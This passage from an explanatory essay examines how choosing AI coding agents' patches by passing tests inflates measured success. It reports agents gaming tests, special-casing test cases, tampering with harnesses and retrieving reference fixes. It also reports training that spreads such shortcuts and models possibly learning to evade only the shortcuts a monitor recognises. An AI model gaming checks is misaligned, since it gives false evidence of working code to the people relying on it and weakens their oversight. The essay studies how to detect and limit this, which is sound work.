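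Attempts at gaming also often fail. Claude Code special-cased only a few test cases on three of the clear problems, and it still mostly failed the visible suite. A harness that keeps only passing programs would discard the failed attempts, so it would deliver fewer gamed programs than the rate of attempts suggests, unless it reran the agent until an attempt succeeded.

The wording of the prompt greatly changed how often models gamed the tests. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks under the loosest prompt, which told it to pass all the tests without modifying them. The rate stayed above 85% when the prompt left out the request to pass the tests, but fell to 1% when the prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 only to 33%, and stricter wording made less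 difference on the SWE-bench tasks.

On those harder tasks, GPT-5 and o3 gamed the tests much less when they could end a run by reporting that the task needed a person. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. GPT-5 and o3 may have been gaming the tests largely because they had no acceptable way to give up.

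Letting agents resubmit after a failure had the opposite effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the gaming rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the ordinary ones from 80% to 83%. This is direct evidence that a repair loop can raise the false-pass rate along with the success rate.

It's unclear whether newer models game checks less. *EvilGenie* tested ten models in a common harness, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant trend in gaming over time. Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less from one version to the next, but they also solved more of the problems honestly. Because the set of problems was fixed, the same decline would appear if the models had only moved their gaming to harder tasks.

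The rate of faulty passes includes ordinary mistakes as well as gaming, though it is sometimes read as a gaming rate. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write new tests for 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. In one of those runs, the agent cut the end off some compressed data because a test checked only that the data had become smaller. In another, the agent overlooked what happens when a program assigns a list to a reversed copy of itself. Only the first looks like gaming, but both count toward the 34.4%.

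### One model, three time horizons

Counting gamed passes as successes can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it scored runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it scored them as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours.

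A little cheating can matter this much because the horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model honestly completes 45% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and passes another 10% by cheating. Its success rate is 45% if the cheating counts as failure, which puts the horizon below 16 hours, and 55% if it counts as success, which puts the horizon above 16 hours. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the two horizons can be far apart. METR doesn't consider the June estimates robust, so the spread between them is more informative than any one of the three.

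### When accepted outputs become training data

A false pass usually affects only one task, but if a team trains a model on the outputs its check accepted, the damage can spread to later tasks.

This kind of training is a normal way to improve a model. In *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, a model produces several candidates for each task, a check picks the good ones, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The Qwen Team did this for web pages, with four candidates per task. The check used a language model to plan clicks and other actions, carried them out in a real browser, and scored the recorded results. Training on the selected pages raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

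Models can learn bad habits from a weaker check. When the Qwen Team rewarded models using judges that saw only source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. This didn't happen with the judge that operated the pages.

The Qwen Team's figures for software tasks can be used to estimate how quickly selection could spread a habit. The model retrieved the solution in 4.3% of all runs but 5.2% of passing runs, because runs that retrieved it passed more often than the rest. If developers trained a model to imitate the passing runs exactly, then repeated the process with each new model, the share of runs that retrieve the solution would reach 24% after ten rounds and 70% after twenty. This assumes that the pass rates never change and that nothing else discourages the habit, so it isn't a forecast. By the same logic, selection would gradually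 remove habits that make a pass less likely. Runs that tampered with the harness, for example, made up 8.3% of all runs but only 5.7% of passing runs.

Actual training runs show some of this spread. The Qwen Team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The team rewarded attempts that passed the tests. In one version, a monitor also read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts such as opening the original fix. Without the monitor, a growing share of the successful attempts relied on shortcuts. Late in such training, the share of tasks solved without shortcuts fell sharply, even though the overall pass rate could still rise.

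| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone comparing only the totals would pick the model trained without the monitor, although the monitor flagged more than four in ten of that model's passes. However, the same monitor helped to train the other model and measured both, so the other model may have learned to avoid only the shortcuts the monitor recognises. The researchers tried to limit this by regularly searching new runs for unfamiliar shortcuts and adding them to the monitor, but they report no separate check of the final 0.6%.

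Kim and colleagues got a different result with a small model that was also trained on test results. Their harness blocked every gaming attempt they confirmed, for example by restoring the original tests if a patch had overwritten them. During training, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed attempts stayed at or below 3%. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and definitions. But it fits the simple explanation that training reinforces gaming when it earns rewards, so attempts that never produce a pass are unlikely to become more common.

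## How quality can fall while the pass rate rises

A patch can give the right answer on every input and still make the code harder to maintain. Suppose an agent makes `parse_date` read `03/04/2026` day first by pasting in a slightly altered copy of the code that handles `2026-04-03`. The function now parses every date correctly, but a programmer who later changes how it treats impossible dates must edit both copies, and may find only one.

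Quality in this wider sense includes how the code behaves on unchecked inputs, how readable it is, how well it fits the project's conventions and how easy it is to change. Tests usually measure part of the first and none of the rest.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to add a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ program and use it for every warning message. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line only and wrote the others directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, only the first line will go there. Under the benchmark's rules, which the project's maintainer helped to set, this fault alone is enough to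 block the merge.

### Three situations behind one rising line

Suppose three teams each see their pass rate rise from 40% to 80% of tasks over a year. Their code can still differ a lot. The figures in the table are made up.

| Situation | Passing patches that are wrong | Passing patches that are correct but badly written | Time a person needs for a typical change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| More false passes | 10%, then 30% | 30% throughout | 2 hours throughout |
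| Constant poor quality | 10% throughout | 30% throughout | 2 hours throughout |
| Accumulating decline | 10% throughout | 30% throughout | 2 hours, then 3 |

False passes can become more common simply because the team allows more attempts, which lowers precision when some tasks are much harder than others.

If the share of badly written patches among those the harness keeps stays the same, the average patch is no worse than before. But twice as many patches now pass, so 100 tasks put 24 badly written patches into the project instead of 12. Extra attempts don't lower that share if badly written patches pass as often as well-written ones.

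When quality declines because problems accumulate, each patch may look acceptable to a reviewer who reads it alone. But the agent builds on its own earlier choices, which makes each feature a little harder to add than the last.

A real project can have false passes, badly written patches and a cumulative decline in its code all at once, and many badly written patches can obviously start such a decline. Each problem needs different evidence. Better tests can reveal false passes, and reviewers can spot bad writing in a sample of passing patches, but detecting a cumulative decline requires following the same code through many changes.

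### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each agent had one attempt per issue. The maintainers reviewed all 265 usable patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. Nobody told them which patches came from an AI.

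Maintainers also disagree about which patches are good, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed.

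The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Many of their objections to the human patches were probably minor, since on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to a merge. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting as acceptable any patch the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way there. After adjustment, the agents' scores were again about half of their test scores.

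The maintainers' reasons show that the gap includes both false passes and poor quality. They rejected some patches for not fixing the issue or having a bug, some for breaking other code, and some for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The study favoured the agents in some ways, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. But the agents had no chance to revise their work, while the human patches had mostly gone through comments and revision before the projects merged them. The researchers therefore don't claim that these agents can't write mergeable code, and they expect that better prompts or feedback could fix many of the faults.

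The agents never saw the tests, and no harness used the tests to choose among patches. A team that used such tests to decide which patches to accept would therefore start with roughly this gap. Rerunning the agents until a patch passed would probably widen it, since patches that pass on later attempts are less reliable.

An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked more closely at what the tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches themselves and found none ready to merge.

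| Fault | In the 11 patches that failed the tests | In the 4 patches that passed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or wrong documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or type problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four patches are too few for precise rates, but the only fault that was much less common among patches that passed the tests was the one the tests were written to detect. A harness that reran this agent until the tests passed would remove most of the patches with a faulty core function and leave the other faults about as common as before, which is the case where quality stays poor.

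The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers needed to do the original work, so the agent's patch could still save time. The estimate is rough, the agent was basic, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

### When agents extend their own code

Both reviews examined patches to code that people had written, so they show a gap between test results and code quality at one point in time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracked programs as agents kept extending them.

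The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its existing program, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses its own design and has to work with it at later checkpoints.

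In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third finds patterns in the code's structure, the fourth repairs what it finds, and the fifth supports three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it in the second and again in the fifth.

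The researchers used two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

*Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each `if` and loop. Each function $f$ then gets a "mass"

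$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose CC is above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with 36 lines and a CC of 12, and another with 16 lines and a CC of 4. Their masses are 72 and 16, so erosion is 72/88, or 82%. If a programmer splits the larger function into three, each with 16 lines and a CC of 5, no function is above the limit and erosion drops to zero, although the program does what it did before.

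Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, a command-line tool for managing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding code to the program's main function. Over eight checkpoints, the function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. Together, these changes multiplied the function's mass by about 18. The first version used a standard library to read the command-line options. By the last, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

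Most of the rise in verbosity came from copying. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines that matched a rule hardly changed.

But the pass rate fell too. Programs passed the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. *SlopCodeBench* therefore doesn't show quality falling while the pass rate rises, and the experiment didn't use checks to select outputs. It does show a kind of decline that a gate could conceal. A harness that reran the agent at every checkpoint until the tests passed could keep the pass rate high while the main function kept growing. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test this.

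It is also unclear how much harm the erosion did. If erosion makes programs harder to extend, agents should do worse at the next checkpoint when the current program is more eroded. But erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, which is practically zero, and its correlation with that checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion might matter more to human readers, or after more than eight checkpoints, but the study has no direct evidence of either.

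### How human projects compare

Human-written code also deteriorates, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history.

| Measure | Agent programs | Human repositories |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
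| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in average levels between agents' code and people's is large. It doesn't depend on comparing agents with the best human teams, because hobby projects with few users scored about the same as famous ones. But the researchers based the verbosity rules partly on faults they had seen in agents' code, so the rules are probably better at finding agents' bad habits than people's.

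The rates per step are harder to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human project's step covers the changes between two sampled commits. Some of the human projects have up to two million lines, so even a bad change barely moves the average. Comparing the share of histories that got worse avoids some of this problem. On that measure, agents look clearly worse for erosion but only slightly worse for verbosity.

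### A prompt that improved the code and lowered the pass rate

Orlanski and colleagues also tried asking for better code. One prompt, called "anti-slop", told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. Another told it to plan before writing. They compared these prompts with the plain one on three OpenAI models.

| GPT-5.5 with | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints that passed every test | Cost per checkpoint |
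| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Anti-slop prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| Plan-first prompt | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

With the prompts, the agents' code started out much better, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time under the anti-slop prompt.

A team that chose among these prompts by pass rate would keep the plain one for GPT-5.5 and get the most eroded code. GPT-5.5 passed only 11 more of the 196 checkpoints with the plain prompt than with the anti-slop prompt, so the difference may partly reflect chance. The difference was smaller for the other two models and averaged 2.4 percentage points across all three. But the example shows how selecting by tests can work against quality even when a team uses the tests to choose prompts instead of patches.

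### Evidence from projects in use

If agents make code worse in everyday use, the code in repositories should have become worse after agents became common. Orlanski and colleagues compared versions from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the human repositories. The median repository's verbosity rose by 0.002 and its erosion by 0.014. Verbosity rose in 55% of the repositories and erosion in 59%.

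These shifts are tiny and could have happened without AI, since projects grow and age. Verbosity rose over the full history of most repositories, even though most of the sampled commits are from before 2024. The data also don't identify which changes an agent helped to write, so a sharp decline in a few projects that rely on agents could go unnoticed among many that don't. GitClear's figures on error-masking code have similar weaknesses.

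Counts of incidents and rework are alternatives closer to what a company cares about, but both are hard to interpret. A team that ships twice as many changes will probably have more incidents even if each change is as safe as before. Dividing by the number of changes doesn't fully solve this, because agents may make changes of a different size. A team that rewrites more code might be repairing an agent's mistakes, or it might be discarding code more freely because new code takes so little effort.

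A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The trial measured time, not code quality, but METR took the 18 tasks in its later review from this trial, partly to explain the slowdown. Developers could plausibly have lost some of the time repairing patches that already passed their tests, though the review doesn't show how much, and the tools are now old.

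### Whether newer models write better code

Code can deteriorate within a project even while each new model writes better code than the last. Evidence that each model does improve on the last is mixed for older models and more encouraging for recent ones.

In the March 2026 study, both the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate rose from model to model, but the pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster. METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release. On scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

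At one step in that series, the score rose without much improvement in the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers would merge hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Mostly, patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and their only remaining fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on 63 issues, and its improvement was mostly in code quality.

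*SlopCodeBench* reports that code quality improved between two GPT models but declined between two Claude models. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and verbosity from 0.50 to 0.32. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48, while the share of checkpoints that passed the tests for their new features rose from 17.3% to 20.9%.

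The Opus results are the closest these studies come to a pass rate rising while quality falls, but the changes are small. The rise in the pass rate amounts to seven checkpoints, and the share that also passed all the tests from earlier checkpoints fell from 9.2% to 8.2%. The trend in verbosity doesn't depend on the exact rules. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, uses 205 distinct rules and shows lower verbosity scores for the three Opus versions, but the scores still rise with each version. The leaderboard includes no models newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

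Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests more recent models on 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. It reports how often a patch is correct, and how often it is both correct and passes several quality gates. These gates check for unnecessary code, check whether the patch follows the project's usual practices, and compare it with an expert's solution. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

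| Model | Correct | Correct and clears the quality gates | Share of correct patches that clear the gates |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
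| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

The newest model from each company produces about twice as many good patches as the oldest one in the table, and a larger share of its correct patches are good. Quality has therefore improved somewhat faster than correctness.

A team watching only correctness would still misjudge individual upgrades. Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on correctness than Opus 4.7, though it produced far more patches that cleared every gate. Opus 5 then scored 18 points higher, but only about four of those points came from patches that also met the quality standard. The rest came from correct patches with poor quality, which rose from about 14 per 100 attempts to 27. A team that merges every passing patch would get more good code after switching to Opus 5, but also about twice as much code that someone may want to clean up.

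These figures depend on two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which compare the patches with the expert's solution. Snorkel AI calibrated the judges' thresholds against human reviewers, but the judges may still give higher scores to code from models like themselves. The tested models also ran at different effort settings, and with 100 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. Because the tasks start from established projects, the results don't show whether programs by the newest models still deteriorate when the agents keep extending them.

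## Keeping a check informative while selecting with it

Once a harness has used a check to choose a patch, the team needs another way to find out whether the patch is correct. Some remedies keep a source of information out of the selection process, and others make false passes rarer.

### Held-out checks and how they wear out

Suppose the team with the date function writes 20 more tests, stores them where no agent can read them, and runs them only on the patch that the harness delivers. The selection did not depend on these tests, so their result still measures the patch.

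Held-out tests stop being held out as soon as their results influence later patches. If the harness discards any patch that fails them and starts again, every patch it delivers will pass all 23 tests. The tests can also become less informative gradually, as when someone changes the agent's instructions and keeps the change if the held-out score goes up.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a rule that limits how fast this can happen. Suppose a team draws 1,000 held-out tests at random from what users actually do. If it builds a program without any information from those tests, the program's held-out score exceeds its true score by 10 points or more with probability at most $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. Now the team starts asking yes/no questions of the held-out set, such as whether the new version beats the old one.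 After $k$ answers there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so the team could have ended up with at most $2^k$ different programs. The probability that its program is overrated by 10 points is then at most

$$2^k e^{-20}$$

The bound is 0.2% after 20 answers. After 30 it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A full score out of 1,000 carries about as much information as ten yes/no answers, so looking at two scores weakens the guarantee as much as 20 answers do. With only 100 held-out tests, nothing is guaranteed after three answers.

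This is a worst case, but simple procedures can also substantially inflate a holdout score. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a model that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 strongest. The model scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no model could do better than 50% on new data.

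Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If a model's training and holdout scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, which uses part of a fixed budget. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though with looser settings than the proof requires.

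A harness could use its visible tests as the training set here. But Thresholdout's budget lasts only if the two scores usually agree. On SpecBench's large programs they often differed by tens of points, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget.

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants can submit many times and see a score on hidden data after each submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to raise this score without learning anything about the task. The entrant submits random yes/no answers, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. If the public score depends on 4,000 answers, a rough calculation suggests that starting with 1,000 random submissions would give the combined entry a public score of about 61%, while its accuracy on other data stays at 50%.

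Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Each improvement makes another lucky one less likely, so someone who submits noise sees very few new scores. The worst-case error depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of that number.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack on the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the hidden sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to an entrant with many accounts. Fifty parallel agents, each with its own best score, are much like fifty accounts, so a harness should keep one best score for all of them.

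Heavy reuse doesn't always do visible harm. Blum and Hardt examined a real contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. The leading submissions' public errors were, if anything, slightly higher than their private ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a submission is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. A harness that makes thousands of attempts and keeps every small gain doesn't follow that rule.

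Even an unused held-out suite covers only a sample of what the program should do. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap on SpecBench doesn't prove a program correct, because its held-out tests are finite. The mathematical guarantees also assume that tests are drawn at random from real use, and hand-written tests seldom are.

### A second check

In the date function example, 20% of patches are correct, the tests accept all of those and one wrong patch in ten, and precision is 71%. Suppose the team adds a model judge with the same error rates. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, only one wrong patch in a hundred passes both, and precision rises to

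$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01} = 96\%$$

If the judge accepts exactly the same wrong patches as the tests, precision stays at 71%, and the judge has added nothing but expense.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. The relevant error rate is how often the judge accepts a wrong patch *that has already passed the tests*.

| Wrong patches past the tests that the judge also accepts | Precision after both checks |
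| :- | :- |
| 10% (independent errors) | 96% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 71% |

A judge's false-pass rate over all wrong patches can therefore be misleading. It may look excellent because the judge rejects patches that don't compile, which the tests would have rejected anyway. A team should measure the judge's false-pass rate on wrong patches that passed the tests.

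An independent second check helps most on tasks where a pass is least reliable. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, it would raise precision on the hard tasks from 17% to 67%. With no limit on attempts, precision over all delivered patches would rise from 55% to 83%. But errors may be least independent on hard tasks, where a confusing request can mislead the agent, the judge and whoever wrote the tests in the same way.

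Model judges often make the same mistakes, so a second judge may add little to the first. A check that works differently will probably add more. For example, a program that looks up stored answers can pass every visible test, but anyone who reads the code should notice the problem. Someone reading the code may also miss a subtle arithmetic error that shows up when the program runs.

The 96% also depends on the agent not seeing the judge's verdicts. If the harness sends the judge's objections back to the agent for repair, the agent may learn to satisfy the judge too, and the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts can rise.

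### Richer visible tests

The visible tests in SpecBench check features one at a time, so an obvious fix is to let the agent see tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues first added tests of several features together, then added combinations about as hard as those in the held-out suite. They did not change the held-out suite.

On the SQL database, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could see combination tests, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed, however many tests the agent could see.

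Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that can combine the features but has no signal to do so. They think the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on the compiler, whose parts depend heavily on each other. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap alone can't confirm them, because harder visible tests can shrink it by lowering the visible score even if the program is no better.

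Richer visible tests still seem worth having, because they at least tell the agent more about what the user wants. But if the team moves a held-out test into the visible suite, it has to write a new held-out test to replace it.

### When to stop trying

The best limit on attempts depends on $c$, the cost of a false pass when a correct patch is worth 1. If a pass on the next attempt would be correct with probability $q$, its expected value is $q - c(1-q)$, so another attempt is worthwhile only if

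$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In the mix of easy and hard tasks, $q$ is 82% on the first attempt, 70% on the second, 53% on the third and 38% on the fourth. Comparing these figures with the threshold gives the limits calculated earlier. At $c = 4$, for example, $q$ must exceed 80%, so only the first attempt is worthwhile.

The rule treats a task with no passing patch as worth 0. If such a task is worth $-h$ instead, the threshold drops to $(c-h)/(1+c)$. At $c = 4$ and $h = 1$, the threshold is 60%, and a second attempt becomes worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues note that $c$ could be far above 1 in security-sensitive work, where attackers may be able to exploit a bug.

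A stopping rule based only on success rates can favor giving more attempts to unsolved problems. Iyengar tested a harness that stopped each programming-contest problem at its first pass and gave the saved attempts to problems still unsolved. Success rose by 0.56 percentage points on average. But the measure counted a false pass as no worse than an unsolved problem, and the public tests in this experiment rarely accepted wrong programs. With weaker tests, the same policy would give its extra attempts to the problems where a pass is the weakest evidence of a correct program.

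Repeated failure can also be a sign that the task is broken. *The Verification Horizon* reports that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks a model never solved in repeated runs than among tasks it usually solved. So after a few failures, it makes sense to have a person read the task before the agent tries again.

The agent also needs a way to stop. GPT-5 gamed contradictory tests much less often when it could report that a task needed a person, but this option works only if the harness accepts the report. If the harness counts the report as a failed attempt and reruns the agent until an attempt passes, it will eventually select one in which the agent didn't report the problem.

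### Calibrating on a small pilot

The best limit and the value of a second check depend on error rates that differ between teams. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a small pilot. The team draws perhaps 8 to 64 candidates for each task in a set, labels every candidate correct or wrong by some trusted method, and records the check's result for each one. SPLIT estimates how difficulty and the check's errors vary, then uses the success formula to predict the result of each available set-up. Set-ups can differ in the models used, the number of candidates, and how often or how strictly the team checks them.

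Iyengar calibrated the planner on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The planner's best versions came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best set-up in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always running the most checks, fell short of that set-up by 2.5 points or more on at least one dataset.

A coding agent's single-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a model judge had to approve its patches. With more attempts, another candidate can replace a rejected one, so the planner used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

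Whether the team should remove the filter depends on how much harm wrong patches do, which Iyengar's success rate doesn't measure. The filter loses 7.4 correct patches per 100 issues. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the filter is worth keeping as long as it stops at least eight of the roughly 67 wrong patches.

The pilot also has to show which tasks the check gets wrong. On GPQA science questions with 64 candidates each, using nine judge calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 10.0 points when it used the judges' average error rates, and 4.6 points when it kept each pilot question's own error rates. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and averaging removed that pattern.

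SPLIT is better at ranking set-ups than at forecasting their success. On the contest problems with real tests, its largest forecast errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points depending on the budget, but most of the error was shared by all set-ups, so it didn't affect the choice. On the same problems, SPLIT had no statistically significant advantage over always using the strongest model. It assumes separate attempts, so it doesn't cover repair loops.

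The labels are the main expense because they have to come from something better than the check being studied. The team has to repeat the pilot when it changes models, because the false-pass rate depends on the model too.

### Reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs

For patches already in production, the most direct way to estimate precision is to draw some at random from all those that passed and have people judge them. If $n$ reviewers' verdicts give a share $\hat{\pi}$ correct, the usual 95% margin is

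$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\pi}(1-\hat{\pi})}{n}}$$

If 80 of 100 reviewed patches are correct, the margin is $1.96 \times 0.04$, or about 8 points, so the true precision is probably between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes 400 reviews. Reviewing 100 patches is about as informative when the harness delivers 100,000 as when it delivers 1,000.

Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass. Suppose 28% of first attempts at the date function pass, and reviewers find 71% of those passes correct. Then about 20% of all attempts are correct and pass, and about 8% are wrong and pass. If the tests never reject correct patches, the other 80% of attempts are wrong, and the false-pass rate is 8/80, or about 10%. To check that assumption, reviewers also have to look at some failed attempts.

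Recording the attempt on which each sampled patch passed is useful. In the mixed example with ten attempts, overall precision is 62%, but 82% for patches that passed on the first attempt and 46% for the rest. A team with these figures could merge first-attempt patches with less review, or lower the limit on attempts.

A review sample can be new every month, unlike a fixed set of held-out tests. But reviewers make mistakes, which the margin of error doesn't include. If they overlook one wrong patch in five, a true precision of 80% will look like 84%. They can also be too strict. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Having two people review some of the same patches at least shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

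A small sample is also likely to miss rare but serious failures. If one accepted patch in 1,000 contains a serious security hole, a review of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Even if none of the 100 patches is wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

### Testing the tests

A team can also look for gaps in the tests before an agent finds them. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the test suite on each altered copy. If a copy still passes, the tests may be missing something. For the date function, a copy that reads the month first fails immediately. But a copy that rejects `3/4/2026` because it has no leading zeros passes all three tests, so the team knows to add a test with a date like that. Some passing copies are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program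 does.

But agents' mistakes often don't resemble small edits to correct code. Yao and colleagues tested SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a benchmark's tests before any agent has run, partly by adding tests that reject altered copies of the reference solution. Across three benchmarks, the added tests caught only 9.9% of the faulty runs that a full audit had found. SWE-ABS also uses other techniques, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of mutation testing, but it suggests that agents' mistakes are hard to predict.

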